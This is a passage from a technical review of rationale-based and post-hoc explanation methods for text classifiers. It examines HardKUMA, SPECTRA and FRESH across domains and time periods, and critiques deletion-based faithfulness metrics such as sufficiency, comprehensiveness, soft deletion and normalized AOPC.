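where θ stands for the selector's weights. Suppose the only open decision is whether to keep "delicious", the selector keeps it with probability q = 0.5, and the cost is 0.3 if it does and 0.9 if it doesn't. The average cost is 0.3q + 0.9(1 − q), which falls by 0.6 per unit of q, so training should raise q. A sample that keeps the word gives an estimate of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, and a sample that drops it gives −0.9 / 0.5 = −1.8. Their average is the correct −0.6, but half of the samples have the wrong sign.

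This noise can make training unreliable when there are many words. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, trained a BERT version of Lei and colleagues' model five times on sentences from film reviews, and its macro F1 ranged from 47 to 84.

### HardKUMA and SPECTRA

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the yes-or-no draw with a weight that can be 0, 1 or anything in between. Their model, HardKUMA, computes two positive numbers a and b for each word, draws u at random between 0 and 1, and calculates

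k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = l + (r − l) · k

z = min(1, max(0, t))

The value k follows a Kumaraswamy distribution, which gives the model its name. The limits l and r lie just outside 0 and 1, so the last step turns many draws into exactly 0 or exactly 1. With a = b = 0.5, l = −0.1 and r = 1.1, the word gets a weight of 0 in about 16% of draws and a weight of 1 in about 21%. The selector can be trained with ordinary gradients because the random number u does not depend on the selector's parameters and, for a given u, z changes smoothly with a and b.

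HardKUMA can also calculate the expected share of words with a non-zero weight, and training can steer that share towards a target. Bastings and colleagues point out that without a penalty on length, the selector can keep the whole text.

The classifier receives each word's vector multiplied by z. A dropped word becomes a zero vector but keeps its place in the sequence, so the classifier could in principle detect the length of the text and the position of the gaps. At test time, HardKUMA sets z for each word to 0, 1 or a fraction, whichever is most likely. A word with a fractional z counts as part of the rationale, even if z is only 0.1.

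SPECTRA removes the random draw altogether. In the version that Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, designed for selecting words from a single text, the selector gives each word a score s_i and then finds the weights between 0 and 1 that maximise

Σ_i s_i z_i + Σ_i r_i z_i z_{i+1} − ½ Σ_i z_i², with Σ_i z_i ≤ B

The terms r_i reward selecting neighbouring words, and B limits the length of the rationale. Suppose "delicious", "pretty" and "noodles" score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, all other words score 0, the limit is one word, and there is no reward for neighbours. The solution gives "delicious" a weight of 0.7, "pretty" 0.3 and every other word exactly 0. If the score of "pretty" rises a little, its weight also rises a little, so gradients can pass through this step. The same text always gets the same rationale.

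Zhao and colleagues do not make clear what rule their SPECTRA model used to select words. They say they used the XorAtMostOne setting, which Guerreiro and Martins define for matching the words of two texts, and they do not report what share of the words SPECTRA kept.

### FRESH

Jain and colleagues avoided training through the choice of words. Their method, FRESH, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune an ordinary classifier on full texts and score the words of each text with an attribution method.
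2. Keep the highest-scoring words, for example the top 20%, and discard the rest.
3. Train a second classifier, with the original labels, on the kept words only.

The attribution scores in the first step need not be faithful to the first classifier, because the rationale explains the second classifier. With words selected by attention, FRESH reached a macro F1 of 91 on AGNews, compared with 94 for a classifier given the full text. On film-review sentences, the scores were 81 and 90.

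| Model | How it selects words | How the selector learns | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardKUMA | Draws a weight from 0 to 1 for each word | Together with the classifier | Word vectors multiplied by the weights |
| SPECTRA | Solves for the best weights under a constraint | Together with the classifier | Word vectors multiplied by the weights |
| FRESH | Keeps the words with the highest attribution scores | Before the second classifier | The kept words |

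For the tests on later periods, Zhao and colleagues built FRESH from two BERT models, using scaled attention to choose the top 20% of tokens. They built HardKUMA and SPECTRA from LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. The natural baseline is therefore a BERT that reads the full text for FRESH, and a full-text LSTM for the other two.

### The case for faithfulness by construction

If the classifier receives only "delicious" and "pretty", it cannot use any other word to make its prediction. Jain and colleagues call explanations made of the selected words faithful by construction, however complicated the classifier is. This guarantee comes from the model's structure, so it applies as much to a review written ten years after the training data as to one from the same week. FRESH also avoids the mismatch between shortened texts and training data that affects deletion tests, because its second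 classifier is trained on fragments from the start.

The guarantee that the classifier used no words outside the rationale does not establish that it used every word inside. If a selector keeps ten words and the classifier relies on one, the rationale still includes the other nine. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they don't clearly understand how the classifier uses the words it receives.

### What the selector can hide

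They also acknowledge that one cannot readily explain why FRESH selected a particular rationale. This is a serious gap because the selector reads the whole text and could do most of the classifying itself.

A selector could work out from a full restaurant review whether it is positive, then keep only the word "the" if it is and only "was" if it isn't. The classifier would learn that "the" means positive. Its predictions would be accurate, and the one-word rationale would contain everything the classifier used. But the rationale would leave out the comments about the noodles, the service and the prices, which affected the prediction only through the selector.

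Training the selector and classifier jointly does not stop them from developing a private code. According to *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023), the usual training objective measures how informative a rationale is by how well the classifier predicts the label from it. A private code can score well on that measure. The penalties on length and gaps don't prevent it either, since a single code word is short and has no gaps.

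FRESH offers less room for such a code, because its selector gets no training signal from the second classifier. Yet the selection can still give away the label. Scaled attention uses the gradient of the first classifier's output for its predicted class, so words that support that prediction tend to rank highest. For example, if a long review calls the food "delicious" and the service "slow", and the first classifier predicts that it is positive, the selector is more likely to keep "delicious" than "slow". The reverse is true if the prediction is negative. The second classifier may then receive only the words that support the first classifier's prediction, and the rationale doesn't show that the first classifier weighed the food against the service.

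One of two possible replies is to change the training. According to Jain and colleagues, Yu and colleagues (2019) required a rationale to contain all the relevant information and added a third, adversarial network to the usual pair. A selector that kept only "the" would violate this requirement because it would leave out "delicious". HardKUMA, SPECTRA and FRESH do not include such a network.

The other reply is that the selected words usually make sense to people, which arbitrary code words would not. In Lei and colleagues' test on beer reviews, 96% of the words selected to predict the appearance rating came from sentences that people had marked as being about appearance. In Jain and colleagues' test, people who saw only scattered words from film reviews labelled 87% of the reviews correctly when FRESH had chosen the words and 65% when the words were random. These results count against a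 purely arbitrary code, but they don't rule out the kind of one-sided selection in the "delicious" and "slow" example, where every selected word makes sense. They also come from ordinary test sets, and a code or a bias could matter more on unfamiliar text.

### Results on other domains

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested HardKUMA and FRESH on the same 12 transfers between review collections that they used for post-hoc explanations. Macro F1 usually fell, as it did for classifiers that read the full text. HardKUMA's score did not differ significantly from that of its full-text LSTM in 9 of the 12 transfers. FRESH's score did not differ significantly from that of its full-text classifier in 5 of the 12 when it used scaled attention to select words. DeepLift, the other of its two better extractors, added no transfers to these five.

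Six of HardKUMA's nine results are convincing. In the transfers among the three Amazon collections, it scored between 1.6 points below the LSTM and 1.5 points above it. The other three results are weak. Trained on SST and tested on IMDB, HardKUMA averaged 65.7 against the LSTM's 71.9, but its scores varied so much between training runs (a standard deviation of 15.1) that a test on five runs was unlikely to detect a six-point difference. The transfer from SST to Yelp has a similar problem. From IMDB to Yelp, HardKUMA scored 47.2 and the LSTM 41.0, while random guessing would score about 50 with two equally common labels, so matching the LSTM on this transfer is not evidence of success.

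With scaled attention, FRESH had a higher F1 than HardKUMA in 11 of the 12 transfers, so the counts of nine and five also do not mean that HardKUMA was the better classifier. FRESH was compared with a stronger reference model, BERT, and FRESH's scores varied less, which makes a small shortfall easier to detect.

The exception is a model trained on Yelp and tested on SST. FRESH fell from 94.0 on Yelp to 59.3 on SST, while BERT fell only from 96.9 to 86.8. The choice of words is one likely reason. On the film-review line "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior", a BERT trained on Yelp gave most weight to "behavior", while two models trained on film reviews focused on "funny". A full-text classifier can still make some use of "funny" when another word ranks higher, but FRESH's second classifier does not receive the word if the selector drops it. Rationale length may have made this worse, since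 FRESH trained on rationales of about 15 tokens from Yelp and then received about three tokens from each SST sentence.

A select-then-predict model can fail on new text because the selector discards useful words or because the classifier predicts the wrong label from the words it receives.

### Results on later periods

The table gives each model's macro F1 on the same-period set, followed by its score on the latest set, Asy2.

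| Dataset | BERT, full text | FRESH | LSTM, full text | HardKUMA | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 89.1 → 85.5 | 87.0 → 83.3 | 84.4 → 79.4 | 81.9 → 77.4 | 80.4 → 77.7 |
| X-FACT | 38.2 → 38.2 | 32.5 → 30.0 | 34.3 → 30.0 | 9.9 → 12.5 | 22.0 → 20.6 |
| FactCheck | 71.1 → 73.5 | 71.8 → 74.2 | 55.6 → 49.8 | 47.3 → 41.9 | 50.5 → 43.2 |
| Digital music | 69.3 → 58.2 | 63.6 → 50.2 | 66.4 → 54.4 | 65.8 → 52.1 | 43.0 → 39.0 |
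| Pantry | 69.6 → 68.1 | 62.2 → 57.8 | 67.4 → 67.0 | 63.5 → 62.7 | 48.9 → 51.5 |
| Yelp | 60.3 → 61.0 | 56.5 → 58.5 | 39.1 → 43.2 | 19.4 → 20.0 | 32.8 → 34.7 |

FRESH lost 13.4 points on digital music reviews and HardKUMA lost 13.7, which does not fit the "small degradation" in Zhao and colleagues' abstract. But the full-text models lost 11.1 and 12.0 points on the same reviews, so selecting words does not explain most of the decline. Of the 18 pairings of a select-then-predict model with a dataset, 15 lost at most 2.3 points more than the full-text reference, and some lost less than the reference. "Mostly robust" is therefore a fair description relative to full-text models.

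FRESH's results are the most informative because it performs reasonably well on most of the datasets when the test data come from the same period as the training data. On later data, it lost 3.7 points on AGNews and BERT lost 3.6, while both gained 2.4 on FactCheck. But on pantry reviews FRESH lost 4.4 points and BERT only 1.5, and on X-FACT FRESH lost 2.5 while BERT lost nothing.

On digital music, the difference between FRESH's and BERT's losses was larger in Asy1 than in Asy2. By Asy1, FRESH had fallen from 63.6 to 52.5, a loss of 11.1 points, while BERT had lost 5.6. BERT then declined faster. FRESH's extra loss of 5.5 points in Asy1 is about four times what would be expected from variation between training runs, whereas its extra losses in Asy2 on digital music and pantry reviews are at most about twice what would be expected. The Asy1 result is therefore the clearest sign in this study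 that selecting words can make a classifier more sensitive to later text.

### Models that failed before time had passed

On X-FACT, HardKUMA scored 9.9 in the same period, against 34.3 for the LSTM, and then 12.7 in Asy1 and 12.5 in Asy2. The published standard deviation across five training runs is 0.0 on all three test sets. The simplest explanation is that every run gave every statement the same label. With five labels, such a classifier scores 9.9 if a third of the statements have that label, and 12.7 if nearly half do. HardKUMA's score would then have risen only because that label was more common in the later test sets.

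On Yelp, HardKUMA scored 19.4 in the same period and the LSTM scored 39.1. HardKUMA kept only 11% of the tokens in that period and 15% in both later periods. On FactCheck, it kept about 79% of the tokens in every period, so a reader learns little from its rationale about which words mattered. Its F1 there was 47.3. Jain and colleagues found in their experiments that both HardKUMA and the model from Lei and colleagues tended to select either everything or nothing, so they had to impose a fixed length at test time to make the comparison with FRESH fair.

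SPECTRA's small losses can also mislead. On digital music, it lost 4.0 points while the LSTM lost 12.0, but SPECTRA started at only 43.0. A classifier that labels every review positive would score about 32 if 94% of reviews are positive, as they are in Chrysostomou and Aletras's version of the data. SPECTRA started about 11 points above that baseline and the LSTM about 34. If the baseline stayed the same, each lost a little over a third of its advantage. *CREST* (2023) cites evidence that SPECTRA is about as robust to perturbed inputs as other select-then-predict models, but testing on altered texts is different from testing on texts written several years later.

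Zhao and colleagues also give a fall from 85 to 77 as an example of HardKUMA's decline on AGNews. The 85 comes from a model trained on the original split, which covered all the years and had three times as much training text. The score of the model trained on the earlier period fell from 81.9 to 77.4, a slightly smaller drop than the LSTM's.

### Does matching the full-text model first predict robustness?

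Zhao and colleagues consider HardKUMA and SPECTRA reliable on later text only if they perform comparably to the full-text model on text from the training period. This condition excludes the failures on X-FACT and Yelp. It is sensible, since a model that starts 20 points behind is not a good choice whatever happens later. It is harder to tell whether a model that matches the full-text model at first will still match it on later text.

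They do not define "comparable". If it means within three points, only four of the 18 pairings qualify: FRESH on AGNews and FactCheck, and HardKUMA on AGNews and digital music. None of the four was more than 2.3 points behind its reference in Asy2, which supports the condition. But most of the experiment has little bearing on the condition, because 11 of the 18 pairings were already more than five points behind on same-period test data. SPECTRA never qualifies. It came closest on AGNews, where it went from 4.0 points behind to 1.7, so an early match isn't strictly necessary.

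HardKUMA comes closest to matching the LSTM on digital music reviews, which Zhao and colleagues use as their own example. It began 0.6 points behind the LSTM, was 2.2 behind in Asy1 and finished 2.3 behind. The first gap is well within the variation between training runs, and the later two are about three times what that variation would usually produce. HardKUMA therefore matched the LSTM on old reviews and was probably slightly worse on new ones. The gap's growth of 1.7 points could be due to chance, because it combines the uncertainty of four averages. The final gap of 2.3 points is small compared with the 13.7 points that HardKUMA lost overall.

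The results on other domains give a stronger reason for caution. FRESH scored within three points of BERT on Yelp but 27.5 points below it on SST. Moving from restaurant reviews to film reviews is a more drastic change than most changes over time, but the result shows that a selector can depend on the vocabulary of its training data even when the model nearly matches BERT on familiar text. On Yelp itself, FRESH already made about twice as many mistakes as BERT, since F1 scores of 94.0 and 96.9 correspond to error rates of about 6% and 3% when the two labels are equally common.

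### Why accuracy does not settle faithfulness

Zhao and colleagues judge a select-then-predict model's rationales by its accuracy. If the selector discards important words, the classifier should predict poorly, so a large drop in accuracy from the full-text model is a useful warning. Accuracy close to the full-text model's is much weaker evidence that the selection is faithful.

Many texts contain more evidence than a classifier needs. Jain and colleagues showed people a passage from each film review instead of scattered words, and these readers labelled 92% of reviews correctly from FRESH's passages and 84% from random passages of the same length. A selector can therefore choose almost at random and still give the classifier enough evidence. If later reviews were more repetitive, accuracy could stay the same while the selection got worse. Comparing FRESH with a classifier trained on random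 words from the same texts would reveal this, just as the random-baseline ratio does for deletion scores.

The selected words may also convey BERT's prediction rather than evidence from the story. FRESH scored 71.8, 72.1 and 74.2 on the three FactCheck sets, slightly above BERT each time. BERT reads the full story before scaled attention selects the words, so its prediction may account for part of this success. As long as BERT classifies well, words chosen to support its predictions will tend to lead the second classifier to the same labels. Researchers could test this by selecting words without using the predicted class, for example by keeping equal numbers of the words that most favour each label, and then training and testing the second classifier on them. If accuracy dropped sharply, the original selection was probably conveying the label.

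FRESH's guarantee of faithfulness applies only to its second classifier, and this would be true even if its F1 exactly matched that of full-text BERT. If an organisation uses full-text BERT to make decisions and shows its users FRESH's rationales, the guarantee doesn't cover those decisions. Two classifiers that are each right on 70% of texts can disagree on as many as 60% of them, if they never make a mistake on the same text.

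Low accuracy does not make a rationale unfaithful. Suppose the classifier that relied on "noodles" were part of a select-then-predict model that kept that word. On reviews of a bad noodle bar, the rationale would show a developer which word caused the classifier's mistakes. If the selector instead kept "delicious" whenever the full text mentioned noodles, the classifier would make the same mistakes on reviews such as "the noodles were anything but delicious", but the rationale would omit the word responsible. Both models would have the same F1 on these reviews in every period.

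## The dispute over what the faithfulness scores measure

If a high sufficiency score means that a rationale contains the important words, a second classifier trained on such rationales should do well. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite when they compared two attribution methods on AGNews. DeepLift's words had lower sufficiency than random words, and InputXGrad's had higher. But FRESH, which trains a second classifier on the selected words alone, had a macro F1 of 81.6 in the latest period with DeepLift's words and 73.7 with InputXGrad's. Zhao and colleagues concluded that sufficiency cannot be trusted. That conclusion is too strong for this result, but there are other reasons to doubt the deletion scores, some of which matter more on later text.

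### DeepLift against InputXGrad

The table gives each method's sufficiency in the latest period, as a ratio to a random baseline, and the macro F1 of FRESH when it uses the words that method selects.

| Dataset (Asy2) | Sufficiency: DeepLift | Sufficiency: InputXGrad | FRESH F1: DeepLift | FRESH F1: InputXGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 0.97 | 1.26 | 81.6 | 73.7 |
| X-FACT | 0.96 | 1.02 | 21.6 | 24.4 |
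| FactCheck | 1.00 | 1.22 | 65.7 | 42.8 |
| Digital music | 0.49 | 0.84 | 56.3 | 44.6 |
| Pantry | 0.76 | 1.52 | 51.0 | 47.4 |
| Yelp | 1.36 | 1.60 | 54.0 | 45.5 |

InputXGrad has higher sufficiency than DeepLift on all 18 test sets across the three periods, but FRESH does better with DeepLift's words on 17 of them. This conflict is just as clear on same-period text, so the passage of time did not cause it. On same-period reviews of digital music, DeepLift's sufficiency is 0.51 times the random score, but FRESH scored 70.9 with DeepLift's words. BERT scored 69.3 with the full text, and FRESH scored 63.6 with scaled attention's words.

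The earlier study of other domains has the same conflict. For a model trained and tested on pantry reviews, Chrysostomou and Aletras reported a sufficiency of 0.19 for DeepLift, 0.25 for random importances and 0.28 for InputXGrad. But FRESH scored 67.2 with DeepLift's words and 48.6 with InputXGrad's. The two studies share two authors and much of their method, so the earlier one is only partly independent confirmation.

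Zhao and colleagues attribute the conflict to sufficiency, but InputXGrad also has higher comprehensiveness than DeepLift on all 18 of their test sets. If the conflict discredits sufficiency, it also counts against comprehensiveness, the other deletion score.

### The layperson test

To investigate the conflict, Zhao and colleagues adapted an "explanation game" that Treviso and Martins had proposed in 2020. A second classifier, the "layperson", has to reproduce the first one's prediction from the explanation alone. The test has four steps:

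1. BERT reads the full text and predicts a label.
2. An attribution method selects the top 20% of the tokens.
3. A FRESH classifier, trained on words that the same method selected, reads only those tokens and predicts a label.
4. The researchers compare the two predictions. The correct label plays no part in the comparison.

They expected the layperson to match BERT most often with scaled attention, less often with InputXGrad and least often with DeepLift, which is the order of the sufficiency scores. Scaled attention did come first on most datasets. But DeepLift consistently beat InputXGrad and sometimes beat scaled attention as well. On both later Yelp test sets, the layperson reproduced BERT's prediction for about 80% of reviews with DeepLift's words and about 55% with InputXGrad's. (Zhao and colleagues describe these figures as shares of reviews in their text and as macro F1 in a caption,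 but the gap is large either way.)

The layperson test comes closer to measuring faithfulness than FRESH's accuracy does, because it uses BERT's own predictions as the target. A rationale can therefore score well by explaining BERT's mistakes. However, the layperson is still a separately trained classifier.

### What a newly trained classifier measures

Suppose BERT relies on "noodles" to recognise positive restaurant reviews and ignores "delicious". One attribution method selects "noodles" and another selects "delicious". BERT still predicts a positive review with high confidence when given only "noodles", so the first method correctly gets high sufficiency and the second gets low sufficiency. If a new classifier is then trained on each method's words, the one trained on "delicious" may well be more accurate, because "delicious" is good evidence of a positive review. It may also agree with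 BERT on most reviews, because both are usually right. The second method would then do well in FRESH and in the layperson test, even though BERT never used the word it selected.

Sufficiency measures how the original classifier responds to the rationale. The test with a newly trained classifier measures how much information about the label the rationale contains, whether or not the original classifier used that information. The two scores can differ without either being wrong. The results for DeepLift and InputXGrad therefore refute the assumption that both tests measure the same thing, but they do not show that either test is flawed.

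An experiment by Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, shows how far apart the two can be. For each film review, they took the classifier's predicted label and selected the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data, measured by dividing each word's frequency in reviews with that label by its frequency in other reviews. The selection used nothing from the classifier except the predicted label, so it contained no information about which words had affected the prediction.

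They then gave the selected words to a separate evaluator called EVAL-X, which had learned to label film reviews with randomly masked words. The original classifier was 92.5% accurate on full reviews. EVAL-X was 83.7% accurate with ten selected words and 92.4% with a hundred. Its designers had intended it to expose explanations that merely encode the prediction, but it did not expose these. DeepLift's success in the layperson test is therefore weak evidence that the words it selects are the ones BERT used.

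There is also some reason to be suspicious of InputXGrad. Chrysostomou and Aletras compared how two models ranked the words in the same texts, one trained on the texts' own domain and the other on a different domain. The models' rankings were always strongly correlated when produced by InputXGrad or Integrated Gradients, but the correlations were low for scaled attention and DeepLift, which gave the best results in FRESH. They interpret low correlations as a sign that a method is less tied to spurious patterns in the training data.

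Another possibility is that InputXGrad's rankings depend heavily on the pretrained BERT from which all the models started. InputXGrad multiplies each gradient by the token's vector, so it may favour words with large vectors whatever the model has learned about reviews. Removing or keeping such words could have a large effect on BERT's output even if they are weak evidence of the label. InputXGrad's deletion scores would then exaggerate its faithfulness, and Zhao and colleagues would be right to distrust them in this case.

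Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested directly whether the deletion scores predict FRESH's accuracy. For each of 18 combinations of training and test data, they ranked their five attribution methods by FRESH's F1 and by each of the two deletion scores, then computed Spearman's rank correlation between the F1 ranking and each score's ranking. Only 4 of the 36 correlations were statistically significant. They concluded that the scores cannot predict how well FRESH will perform.

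With only five methods, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be significant, so a moderate relationship would usually not be detected. 33 of the 36 correlations are positive, with an average of 0.41 for sufficiency and 0.36 for comprehensiveness. A single method can also change a correlation considerably. On pantry reviews, four of the five methods come in nearly the same order on sufficiency and on F1 in FRESH, but the published correlation is only 0.16 because DeepLift has the lowest sufficiency and almost the highest F1. The evidence fits a weak or moderate link better than no link.

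### Texts with missing words

Many researchers have objected that removing words from a text may make a classifier less confident because the altered text is unlike its training data, not because evidence has been lost. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, considered this objection incomplete because, for a given trained classifier, removing the words certainly did change the prediction. They were more concerned about where the classifier's response to a fragment comes from.

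Their example is a BERT model trained to label single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a placeholder token and records how the prediction changes. Every score depends on BERT's prediction for the placeholder, which never occurred in the labelled data. That prediction comes from BERT's earlier training, the random starting weights and the training settings. People expect a word's score to reflect what the classifier learned from the labelled examples, so they will misunderstand one that partly reflects these other influences.

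How words are deleted also matters. Hase and colleagues removed the same randomly chosen tokens from texts in five ways and measured the loss of accuracy. With an ordinary BERT, accuracy fell least when they used the placeholder or stopped BERT from attending to the removed tokens. On sentences from film reviews, replacing the tokens' vectors with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the placeholder did. Zhao and colleagues used zero vectors as the reference input for Integrated Gradients and DeepLift in their tests, so those methods start from an input that BERT handles badly.

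Hase and colleagues propose training the classifier on fragments as well as full texts. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Accuracy on texts with random deletions rose by as much as 22.9 points, and the choice of deletion method hardly mattered any more.

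The faithfulness scores often became worse after this training on fragments. For questions about Wikipedia passages (the BoolQ dataset), LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 to 36.3 percentage points. On FEVER, it fell from 33.9 to 22.1. Some scores improved, such as the sufficiency of Integrated Gradients on BoolQ, which went from 20.8 to 9.1 by the original definition, where lower is better. LIME scored better than Integrated Gradients on both measures in all five datasets of the main comparison, both before and after the training.

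Hase and colleagues attribute the worse scores to how easy it is to find fragments that push an ordinary classifier to extreme confidence. One of their methods tries random rationales, with a budget of typically 1,000 passes through the classifier, and keeps the one with the best score. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, it achieved a sufficiency of −1.5 points with ordinary BERT, meaning that BERT was slightly more confident on the fragments than on the full texts. With the classifier trained on fragments, the figure was 15.4. This simple search also had better sufficiency than LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons. A very good sufficiency score may therefore reflect a classifier's odd response to an unusual fragment.

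Training on fragments produces a different classifier from the one that would otherwise be used. A developer can train this way from the start, with slightly less accuracy, but cannot use the method to check whether past explanations of an existing classifier were faithful.

### Two shifts at once

In a same-period test, only the fragments differ from the training data. In a later-period test, the full texts may also differ from it, and the fragments differ both because they have gaps and because the remaining words are new or used in new ways. The score is the difference between the classifier's confidence in the full text and in the fragment, so it combines the effects of the gaps and the language change with the effect of the missing evidence.

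A random baseline removes this problem only under certain conditions. Suppose that deleting the rationale from an earlier review lowers confidence by 0.30 because evidence is missing and by 0.10 because the text has gaps. Deleting the same number of random words removes less evidence, so it lowers confidence by 0.06 for the missing evidence and 0.10 for the gaps. On a later review, the missing evidence has the same effects, but the gaps lower confidence by 0.20 because the surrounding words are less familiar.

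| | Earlier review | Later review |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale deleted | 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 |
| Random words deleted | 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16 | 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.26 |
| Random-baseline ratio | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Difference | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Comprehensiveness rises and the ratio of the method's score to the random baseline's falls, even though the method identifies the evidence equally well in both periods. In this case, the difference between the two scores would be the better measure. But deleting the most important words may leave a more unusual text than deleting random ones, in which case neither the ratio nor the difference fully corrects the score.

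Training on fragments would get the classifier used to gaps but not to new words and topics, because the fragments come from the training period. Repeating the FactCheck test with such a classifier would still be useful. If the ratios for the later stories again fell to about 1.0, gaps would be a less likely explanation.

The classifier's confidence in the full text also limits the possible scores. If that confidence is c, confidence in a fragment can be anything from 0 to 1, so the drop can be anything from c − 1 to c. Before any normalising, the best possible comprehensiveness is therefore c, and the best possible sufficiency by the original definition is c − 1. When confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.70, the best comprehensiveness falls from 0.95 to 0.70, while the best sufficiency improves from −0.05 to −0.30. Hsia and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since lower confidence makes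 a better sufficiency score possible but reduces the highest possible comprehensiveness. Zhao and colleagues expected both scores to fall along with confidence, but only the limit on comprehensiveness gets worse.

### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

Hsia and colleagues showed that the scores can be made to rise while a classifier's predictions and explanations for ordinary texts stay the same. They put a wrapper around an existing classifier. Inside the wrapper, a second BERT model detects whether an input is a full text, a rationale on its own, or a text with its rationale removed, and for which label. The wrapper then responds in one of three ways:

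- For a full text, it returns the original classifier's prediction.
- For a rationale on its own, it reports a confidence of 1 in the label.
- For a text without its rationale, it reports a confidence of 0.

On film reviews, the macro F1 stayed at 92.4, but the comprehensiveness score of attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89. On BoolQ, the score of Integrated Gradients rose from 0.03 to 0.73. Even random explanations scored higher on film reviews, rising from 0.01 to 0.65, while LIME scored only 0.38 with the unwrapped classifier. Most of the scores fell short of their maximum because the detector made some errors.

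Such a wrapper has to be built deliberately, so the experiment does not show that the scores of ordinary classifiers are this misleading. It does show that the scores are unsuitable as proof of faithfulness when a developer has a reason to want good results. It also shows that behaviour on real texts does not determine the scores, since two classifiers can give the same answer to every review that a customer writes and still have comprehensiveness scores of 0.18 and 0.89. Scores may likewise change on later text because the classifier handles fragments of that text differently, even if its use of the words in complete texts has changed little.

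### Deleting words in part

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, proposed a gentler test in which no word has to disappear completely. Their soft scores keep each number in a token's vector with probability q and replace it with zero otherwise. If a_i is the importance that the attribution method gives to token i, then

q = a_i for soft sufficiency

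q = 1 − a_i for soft comprehensiveness

For a word with an importance of 0.8, soft sufficiency keeps about 80% of the numbers in its vector and soft comprehensiveness keeps about 20%. For a word with an importance of 0.1, the shares are 10% and 90%. Both scores then compare the predictions for the damaged text and the full text, as the ordinary normalised scores do. Soft deletion uses the importance of every word, so nobody has to choose a rationale length.

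To compare the soft scores with the ordinary ones, they used diagnosticity, a measure that Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022. It is based on the assumption that an attribution method's explanation is usually more faithful than a random one for the same text. Diagnosticity is the share of pairs, each containing a method's explanation and a random one for the same text, in which the method's explanation has a strictly higher faithfulness score.

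| Score | Whole words deleted | Soft deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

These are averages over five attribution methods and four datasets. A value below 0.5 means that the method's explanation beat the random one in fewer than half of the pairs. Ties count as failures, so the random explanation did not necessarily win most pairs. If the method won 40% of the pairs, lost 30% and tied 30%, diagnosticity would be 0.40. Still, the supposedly better explanation won well under half of the pairs under the ordinary scores. It won slightly more than half under soft comprehensiveness and less than half under soft sufficiency.

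On AG News, however, soft sufficiency did worse than the ordinary version (0.294 against 0.385). Soft deletion also leaves the argument about DeepLift unsettled, because DeepLift has the highest diagnosticity of the five methods with soft comprehensiveness (0.561) but the lowest with soft sufficiency (0.441, just below InputXGrad's 0.444).

The formulas could also give good scores to an attribution method that doesn't distinguish between words. If a method gave every word an importance of 0.9, soft sufficiency would keep 90% of the text's information and soft comprehensiveness would remove 90% of it, so both scores would probably be excellent. To compare methods fairly, their importances must have the same total.

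One of Zhao and Aletras's examples may have this problem. For a news story about softball, Integrated Gradients gave the words very similar importances. When Zhao and Aletras deleted whole words, its comprehensiveness was 0.186, close to the 0.194 of a random explanation. With soft deletion, Integrated Gradients scored 0.997 and the random explanation 0.003. They present this as a strength of soft deletion, since a model might really give all the words equal weight. But similar importances cannot single out the words that matter, so this large advantage may come from how much of the text each explanation removed.

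A later comparison suggests that the soft scores may also be less sensitive. In *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024), the random-baseline ratio for ordinary comprehensiveness on French tasks was 1.51 for a French model and 1.06 for a multilingual one. With soft deletion, both ratios were 1.10. Either the original gap reflected how the models respond to deleted words, or the soft score failed to detect a real difference. Averaged over tasks and methods, all of the soft ratios lie between 0.98 and 1.22, a narrow range that makes differences hard to detect. Similarly, if a soft score stayed the same across two periods, it would be unclear whether faithfulness had stayed the same or the score had failed to detect a change.

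### Measuring against the best and worst order

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, addressed another problem, which is that even a perfect explanation can score better on one classifier than on another. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average fall in the output as words disappear one after another. Take two linear classifiers that read the same four words and give an output of 1.0. In the first, the words contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In the second, they contribute 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Removing the words in order of importance gives these results:

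First classifier: (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.75

Second classifier: (0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.90

Both rankings are perfect, but the second classifier gets the higher comprehensiveness because it relies on fewer words. Removing the words in the worst order gives 0.50 for the first classifier and 0.35 for the second. Edin and colleagues therefore place each score between the two limits:

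normalised AOPC = (score − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

Both classifiers now score 1 for comprehensiveness. The normalisation by Carton and colleagues does not account for how the evidence is spread over the words.

Finding the exact limits means trying every order, so it is practical only for very short texts. For longer ones, Edin and colleagues used beam search, which builds orders one word at a time and keeps only the best few at each step. Keeping five was enough on most datasets, and a 100-word text then took about a minute on an A100 processor. AG News required keeping 1,000, so a typical 37-word article there needs about 27 times as many passes through the model as the 100-word text. A researcher could therefore test a sample of articles from each period, but probably not all 9,358 in each AG News test set of the 2022 study.

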